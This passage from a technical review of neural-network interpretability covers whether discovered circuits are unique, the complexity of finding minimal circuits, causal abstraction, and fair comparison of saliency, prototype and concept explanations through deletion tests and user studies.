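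Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these sets are unlike backup heads because both support the task during normal operation. Their results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first set from the full network, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections remained. Either the shared connections are crucial, or the roughly 30,000 connections outside both sets interfere when the first set is missing.

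The 96 shared connections are also about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would share, despite the penalty, which could indicate a common core. But as the team collected 20 sets, the part common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a set with only three connections and could still find good alternatives after removing any one of the three. There is good evidence that many different subnetworks can do the task, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses them all. A search over thousands of connections may assemble a working subnetwork that the model doesn't rely on, much as selecting units in VGG16 produced a better chainsaw detector than the full network.

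### Why the smallest component is hard to find

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that listing every sufficient component and picking the smallest is infeasible in general. In its basic problem, we are given a feedforward network, one input and a number n, and must find at most n neurons that produce the same output as the whole network when we remove all the others.

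This problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Small changes to the problem can make it much harder or easier.

| Question, for one input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most n neurons? | NP-complete |
| What is a minimal sufficient circuit, of any size? | unknown |
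| How many minimal sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete, at least as hard as any NP-complete problem |
| What is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't lose? | solvable in polynomial time |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen group? | hard in general, manageable for a small group |

The basic problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then just checking a proposed circuit is difficult. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Approximation doesn't help much either, since Adolfi and colleagues rule out any efficient method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or that can get within any chosen percentage of its size. They also rule out three kinds of method that allow occasional errors or delays.

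These results depend on standard conjectures, such as that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution. They also describe the worst case, so trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The proofs cover plain feedforward networks with single neurons as elements. Transformers contain such networks, so the results are also relevant to searches for individual neurons in language models.

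The fourth question in the table can be solved quickly because the circuit doesn't have to be small. Suppose we remove neurons in a fixed order until none are left. The output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so at some step removing one neuron makes it wrong. We can find such a step by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit just before that step is sufficient and needs that neuron to stay so, but it may contain many others it doesn't need.

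Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to judge how far a circuit is from the smallest. They collect blocking sets of up to three elements and calculate the smallest set that contains at least one element from each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that set. In some of their runs, a simple search that deleted elements one by one found a circuit of this size, so no smaller faithful circuit existed.

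Their faithfulness tests also cover every input within a small distance of the chosen images, which ordinary searches don't check. For networks that read handwritten digits, an ordinary search returned circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19.2% of them stayed faithful for all nearby inputs. The circuits with guarantees averaged 15.8 neurons, and all of them stayed faithful. A search that checks only a sample of inputs can therefore return a component that is too small. Finding a circuit with guarantees took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second, and current methods of this kind can't handle the largest models.

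### Choosing among the candidates

One response is to report every minimal component. This works for an OR gate, but the list can become very long. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step has its own two nodes, either of which can perform it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient components, each with ten nodes, but only ten minimal blocking sets, one for each pair. Listing the ten pairs gives the same information and is easier to read.

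A second response is to choose the component according to its purpose, as Adolfi and colleagues do when they match kinds of circuit to uses. A sufficient circuit gives a short description and can run in isolation. Disabling a behaviour requires removing a set that includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so that none is left intact. For the OR gate, either node is enough for a description, but disabling the output requires removing both. Removing the Name Mover Heads alone would likewise be a poor way to stop GPT-2 from completing these sentences correctly, since it reduces the margin by only 5%.

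Philosophers who study mechanisms separate *decomposition* from *localisation*, two steps that tend to merge in a search for the smallest component. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies their ideas to neural networks. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions or a system into parts, and localisation matches functions to the parts that perform them. Localisation requires evidence that something in the system performs each function.

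In the GPT-2 example, splitting the task into "find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other" is functional decomposition, and assigning these steps to heads is localisation. The decomposition can be unique even when the localisation isn't. For example, several heads output the remaining name or can take over that step. An explanation can name the function and list the components that can perform it, without declaring one head responsible.

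*Causal abstraction* is a way to test a proposed match between functions and parts of a network. A researcher writes an algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then replaces a part's value with its value from a run on another input, as in activation patching, and makes the same substitution in the algorithm. The match holds only if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every substitution. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that we need such abstractions because nobody can keep track of billions of individual nodes.

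This test rejects some explanations that look correct on ordinary data. If u and v are equal for every input, the explanation "the output copies u" predicts the OR gate's output perfectly. But if we set u to 0, its value in another run, while v stays at 1, that explanation predicts 0 and the gate outputs 1. The explanation "the output is 1 if u or v is 1" passes the test.

Causal abstraction still doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Two algorithms pass in the six-node example:

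- Output q, with v1 as the variable.
- Take p and "p or q but not both", and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The variables are v2 and v4.

Substituting the opposite value for v2 flips the output of both the network and the second algorithm. The same is true of v4, and of v1 with the first algorithm. If we substitute opposite values for both v2 and v4, the two flips cancel in both the network and the algorithm. Both algorithms therefore pass every substitution test, although "output q" is much simpler. To prefer it, we need a rule that favours simplicity in addition to the test.

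The remaining option is to accept that some functions have no single location. Chen, Jin and colleagues propose that many sparse, mostly separate subnetworks in a language model can support the same task. They still regard the circuits researchers find as meaningful, but as examples from a larger set. On this view, a circuit can be one of several smallest components rather than the only one.

How far this applies seems to vary with the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that appeared responsible for language models' answers to questions. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Conclusions about the same neurons also changed completely depending on whether they were set to zero or given values from other inputs. Changing the ablation method may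 therefore remove some apparent ties between components and create new ones.

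## Comparing methods that explain different components

People compare explanation methods by categorizing them, scoring them, or asking users which ones help. Most of these comparisons don't account for which component each method explains, so they can rank two correct explanations against each other as if one had to be wrong.

### What taxonomies record

*Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) reviews ten schemes for classifying explanation methods. Six methods appear in more than one scheme, and the schemes classify four of the six differently. For example, most schemes classify LIME as a local method, meaning that it explains single predictions, but one classifies it as both local and global.

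Some classification schemes also mix the component being explained with the form of the explanation. One sorts explanations into examples, attribution, rules and "hidden semantics", although examples and rules are forms of explanation and hidden semantics concerns a part of the model. Another puts attention-based explanations, named after a component of language models, next to rule discovery and summarisation. A method that derives rules from attention weights therefore belongs in two of its categories.

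Søgaard proposes classifying explanation methods in two ways. A method is global if it fits something to a sample of inputs, and otherwise local. It is backward if it passes gradients or relevance scores back through the network, and otherwise forward. This scheme is clearer than most of those it replaces, but it doesn't classify methods by what they explain. For example, gradient maps of A's logit, of the margin between A and B, and of h1 are all local and backward.

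Søgaard classifies concept activation methods as global and forward. This describes how the concept vector is fitted, but a TCAV score also requires the gradient of a class's logit, so the complete method is backward by his definition. A scheme that recorded which component each method explains would list the vector and the score separately.

He also argues that local methods can't be unfaithful, because they only compute quantities, which people may then misinterpret. This is true of a gradient map, which is exact for whatever number we differentiate. The argument is less convincing for the relevance methods that return nearly the same map for every class. Such a map is the correct result of the method's rule but explains its named class poorly, and we can judge this only if someone has stated what the map is meant to explain.

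Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers and also found that they put the same methods in different categories. He distinguishes taxonomies that sort methods by how they work, by the kind of result they give, by several independent dimensions, or by a mixture of these. None of the four approaches is organised around the component. He regards some differences between taxonomies as reasonable, since a developer and a person choosing a tool need different information. The approach with independent dimensions allows new ones, so the target of an explanation could easily be added as a dimension.

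### Deletion and insertion tests

A score needs a target even more than a category does, because it measures a particular output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that have become the most popular ways to score saliency maps. The deletion test removes pixels from a photograph, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. A small area under the curve is better because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

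Both tests score a map as an explanation of a class's probability. A correct map of a hidden neuron can therefore score poorly if the neuron has little influence on that class. Even a map of the class's logit can score worse than a map of the margin.

To see this in the small network, we add a third input, x3 = 8, that feeds both logits with a weight of 1. It raises the logits from 5 and 2 to 13 and 10 without changing the probabilities. Gradient times input gives (6, −1, 8) for the logit of A and (6, −3, 0) for the margin. We set the inputs to zero in the order given by each map and add up the outputs recorded after each step.

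| Map | Order of removal | Total for the logit of A | Total for the probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | x3, x1, x2 | 5 + 1 + 0 = 6 | 0.953 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.953 |
| Margin | x1, x3, x2 | 9 + 1 + 0 = 10 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Lower totals are better, so each map beats the other when the test measures that map's target. With only the original two inputs, the test can't distinguish the maps, because deletion uses only the order of the inputs and the gradient maps (3, −1) and (3, −3) both put x1 first.

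Petsiuk and colleagues measure the probability in their deletion test, while *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) defines deletion with the logit. The "deletion scores" that two papers report for the same maps can therefore measure different quantities.

We can also adapt the test to other targets. An object detector outputs labelled boxes rather than one class for the whole picture, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures how similar the detector's output on a partly masked picture is to the original detection. Xu-Darme and colleagues adapted the test to prototypes by masking pixels and recording the similarity score.

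### The replacement value also changes the ranking

After choosing the right output, an evaluator still has to decide what to replace the removed pixels with. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same classifier. The deletion ranking depended heavily on whether they replaced pixels with zero, an average, noise or something else. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the score partly measures how the classifier handles such images.

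The problem occurs even in a model with two weights. Suppose the output is x1 + 3x2 and the input is (6, 1). The gradient is (1, 3), which ranks x2 first, while gradient times input is (6, 3), which ranks x1 first.

| Replacement | Total if x1 goes first | Total if x2 goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Set the input to 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Lower the input by 0.5 | 8.5 + 7 = 15.5 | 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 |

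Gradient times input gets the best deletion score when inputs are replaced with zeros, and the plain gradient gets the best score when they are decreased slightly. Picard and colleagues prove the result for zeros in any linear model. They make the corresponding claim for the plain gradient with added noise between 0 and 1, but their argument seems to have a sign error. This noise raises the inputs on average, so starting with the largest weight would give the worst deletion score, not the best. The claim holds for noise that lowers the inputs. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone for noise and on weights times inputs for zeros.

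One proposed replacement is an artificial image that makes the layer before the logits output only zeros. It removed information more effectively than the usual replacements and stayed closer to the training data. It is a sensible neutral point for a class logit, but not for every target. In the small prototype network, for example, a latent vector of (0, 0) still has a similarity of 0.182 to A's prototype and 0.054 to B's, so it favours A.

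The shape of a map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the deletion test favours sharp maps, while the insertion test favours spread-out ones. It argues that deletion is the better test because it starts near the real photograph. The paper's own method also does best on deletion, but its reason for preferring that test is consistent with the later finding about unfamiliar images.

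### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they do when explanation methods conflict. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most looked for differences in the most important features, their order or their signs. All but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

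In 86% of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, respondents either chose between conflicting explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

The measures that Krishna and colleagues propose include feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, ignoring signs. For the two maps of the three-input network, feature agreement is 0 when k is 1, because x3 ranks first in one map and x1 ranks first in the other. It is 0.5 when k is 2. Both maps are exact, so they disagree only because they have different targets.

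It is unclear how much of the reported disagreement between methods arises because they explain different components. Krishna and colleagues compare explanations of "the same model prediction", which could mean a logit, a probability or a margin. One way to find out is to vary the target and the method separately. The results for the original two-input network are below.

| | Map of A's logit | Map of the margin |
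|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (3, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (6, −3) |
| Size of x2's score relative to x1's | 0.33 and 0.17 | 1 and 0.5 |

Changing the target from the logit to the margin triples the relative size of x2's score with either method. Changing the method from the gradient to gradient times input halves it for either target. Here the target matters more, but how much each choice matters depends on the network and the input. The same design would work for a real classifier, where one could compare several methods and measure feature agreement along each row and column.

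Different targets are unlikely to explain all the disagreement. Many business models, such as those that approve or refuse loans, have two classes and a single output. That output is already a margin, so its gradient map ranks the features in the same order as a map of the probability. Two methods can also disagree when the target is the same, as in the example of x1 + 3x2, because a slope and a contribution measure different things.

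Some researchers try to remove disagreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, and lets the developer choose how strongly to favour agreement. This may make a model easier to monitor, but agreement isn't evidence that an explanation has the right target. In the randomisation test, setting both weights into B to zero made the maps of A's logit and of the margin identical without making either more accurate.

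### Testing descriptions of the same unit

A comparison is easier to interpret when every explanation is about the same component. Oikarinen and colleagues do this for verbal descriptions of units, such as "this neuron responds to pets". They define a unit as any function that turns the network's input into a single number, including a neuron, a convolution channel, a concept direction and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A margin or a prototype's similarity score also fits this definition.

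The framework treats a score for a unit's description as a calculation on two lists that cover the same inputs. One list contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the described concept is present. The framework covers the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, which often used different scores without giving a reason.

To test which scores are reliable, they start from a correct description and make it worse in one of two ways. They either remove half of its concept labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow, or add random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of real units for which each score fell noticeably, averaged over eight settings with vision and language models.

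| Score | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two that combine precision and recall. Recall here is the share of the inputs that most strongly activate the unit that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

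Most failures come from units that rarely activate. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 1,000 pictures and the description matches all ten. If the description also matches ten pictures on which the unit doesn't fire, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.99, but intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. The last row of the table matters because researchers often save effort by testing a few of the strongest inputs together with a few random ones, which makes a reliable score unreliable. The common practice of showing people only a unit's top pictures is equivalent to measuring recall, so it can't detect a description that is too broad.

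Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones for units whose function they already knew, such as the output nodes of a classifier. Correlation scored highest, at 0.877, where 1 is perfect, while recall scored 0.672. This is good evidence for using correlation, although they present their checks as necessary conditions, not as proof that a score is reliable.

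Even a reliable score measures only how well a description fits a unit, not the unit's causal role. To compare description methods, we also have to test them on the same units. If one method scores 0.8 on autoencoder features and another scores 0.6 on neurons, the features may simply be easier to describe.

### A human study of Grad-CAM and prototypes

Scores for saliency maps don't apply directly to prototypes, so *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared different kinds of explanation by giving people the same tasks with each. It included 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The methods included Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of a picture.

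In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for bird photographs.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
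|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right class chosen from four, when the model was correct | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. This supports Kim, Meister and colleagues' main conclusion that explanations can make people trust a model when they shouldn't.

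In the last row, Grad-CAM did better than ProtoPNet by 17 percentage points, a gap that is unlikely to be chance given 50 participants per study and the reported spread of results. But the gap may not mean that Grad-CAM is the better explanation method, because the networks and the targets of the explanations also differed. Grad-CAM explained an ordinary classifier, and each map was about a class. ProtoPNet explained its own predictions by showing matches between prototypes and parts of the photograph.

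The researchers also simplified ProtoPNet's explanation after pilot studies showed that the full version was too complex. Participants had to choose a class from the matched regions, without the similarity scores and class weights that the network uses to compute the class. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for hiding these values and for splitting the prototypes by class. Although the paper proposes a rival evaluation method, its objection is sound. In the ProtoTree task, by contrast, participants saw most of the model's decisions and made only the last two themselves.

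In the same study, when the classifier was wrong, people using Grad-CAM chose the correct bird 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When they had to choose the class the network had predicted, they succeeded 53.6% of the time. The maps carried information about the classifier's output but not about its mistakes. Predicting the output is the fairer test for a method that explains a class logit, though spotting mistakes may matter more to the user.

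The study is therefore evidence of how well these displays helped non-experts with these tasks, but it can't show that explaining a class is better than explaining a prototype. It also provides direct evidence about the prototype similarity unit, because participants rated how similar the matched regions looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. This agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that a network's similarity scores can differ from human judgments of similarity.

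### Which comparisons are fair

Two explanations are directly comparable if they have the same target and we can convert them to the same terms. The table applies these two conditions to five methods.

| Method | What it reads | Target | Terms | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | the network's gradients for one image | a number the user selects, often a class's logit | pixels | other pixel maps of the same number |
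| Grad-CAM | one layer's activations and a logit's gradients | one class's logit | positions in the layer | other scores for the same positions and logit |
| ProtoPNet's display | the encoder's output and the prototypes | one prototype's similarity score | image regions and a training patch | pixel maps of the same similarity score |
| TCAV | activations and gradients for many images | one class's logit across those images | a concept direction | other directions for the same layer, logit and images |
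| Sparse autoencoder feature | one layer's activations | the feature's value | example inputs or a verbal description | other descriptions of the same feature |

If ProtoPNet's display included the similarity scores and class weights, we could also compare each prototype's weighted contribution to a class's logit with another way of dividing that logit among the same prototypes. A sparse autoencoder feature becomes part of an explanation of a logit when we measure how much removing the feature changes the logit.

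A comparison can follow four steps.

1. Declare the target of each explanation, including the layer and the inputs it covers.

2. Align the targets. To compare a gradient map with a prototype display, calculate the gradient of the prototype's similarity score instead of the gradient of a logit. For a concept direction v, use the gradient of v · a, where a stands for the layer's activations. An autoencoder feature also has a gradient map, which we get by following its value back through the autoencoder's encoder and the network.

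3. Apply the same intervention to both explanations and measure its effect on the shared target. State the replacement value, and repeat the test with another one to see whether the ranking changes.

4. Report results for unaligned targets separately. Don't combine them into one ranking or average their scores.

In the small prototype network, the target could be the input's similarity to A's prototype, which is 0.693. The gradient of this similarity with respect to the inputs is (−1, −1), so a small increase in either input lowers it. Prototypical Relevance Propagation assigns nearly all of the score to h1. If it then uses the z⁺ rule, which follows only positive contributions, x1 receives all of the score and the map is about (0.69, 0).

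The maps still look very different after we align their targets, so we test both with the same changes.

| Change to the input | Similarity to A's prototype |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| x1 set to 0 | 0.405 |
| x2 set to 0 | 0.693 |
| x1 raised by 0.1 | 0.599 |
| x2 raised by 0.1 | 0.599 |

Setting the inputs to zero supports the relevance map, because only x1 makes a difference. Raising them slightly supports the gradient, because both inputs have the same effect. We can now attribute the remaining disagreement to the kind of change each method describes. If we had used the gradient of A's logit instead, about (−1.1, −0.9), part of the difference would have come from B's prototype, which A's prototype display doesn't cover.

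The results of two methods can't always be aligned. TCAV gives one number for a set of images, while a Grad-CAM map gives many numbers for one image. We can calculate TCAV's directional derivative for a single image, but it still measures the effect of a concept rather than a position. In such cases, it is better to present the two results side by side and state what each one describes.

### Usefulness as the only standard

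One could object that users don't care about components. A birdwatcher wants to identify the bird and a doctor wants to make the right diagnosis, so the best explanation is the one that helps them most. On this view, Kim, Meister and colleagues were right to compare methods on the same task, whichever component each method explained. They also found almost no correlation between people's confidence in Grad-CAM's explanations and automatic scores of how well the maps located the object, so such scores are a poor substitute for testing people.

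User studies are useful here because someone choosing between two finished systems can compare how well people perform with each, even if the explanations target different components. The result applies to the whole system, including the network, the explanation and the display.

But how we measure usefulness matters. Participants in the same study valued the explanations, although these had often failed to help them recognise wrong predictions. They said a model without explanations would need to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the risk involved, before they would prefer it. *Unifying VXAI* likewise warns that how plausible an explanation seems to people needn't match how accurately it describes the model. It adds that when an explanation looks strange, people can't reliably tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

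Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of why plausibility can mislead. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct map should highlight the road. People who expect the map to highlight the car may rate it below an incorrect map that leaves out the road.

People who build or test a prototype display, unlike the birdwatcher who uses it, also need to know why an explanation fails to help. If users do badly with the display, the cause could be the encoder, the way the display finds the matching region, or the missing class weights. Each cause requires a different repair, and a single measure of usefulness can't distinguish them.
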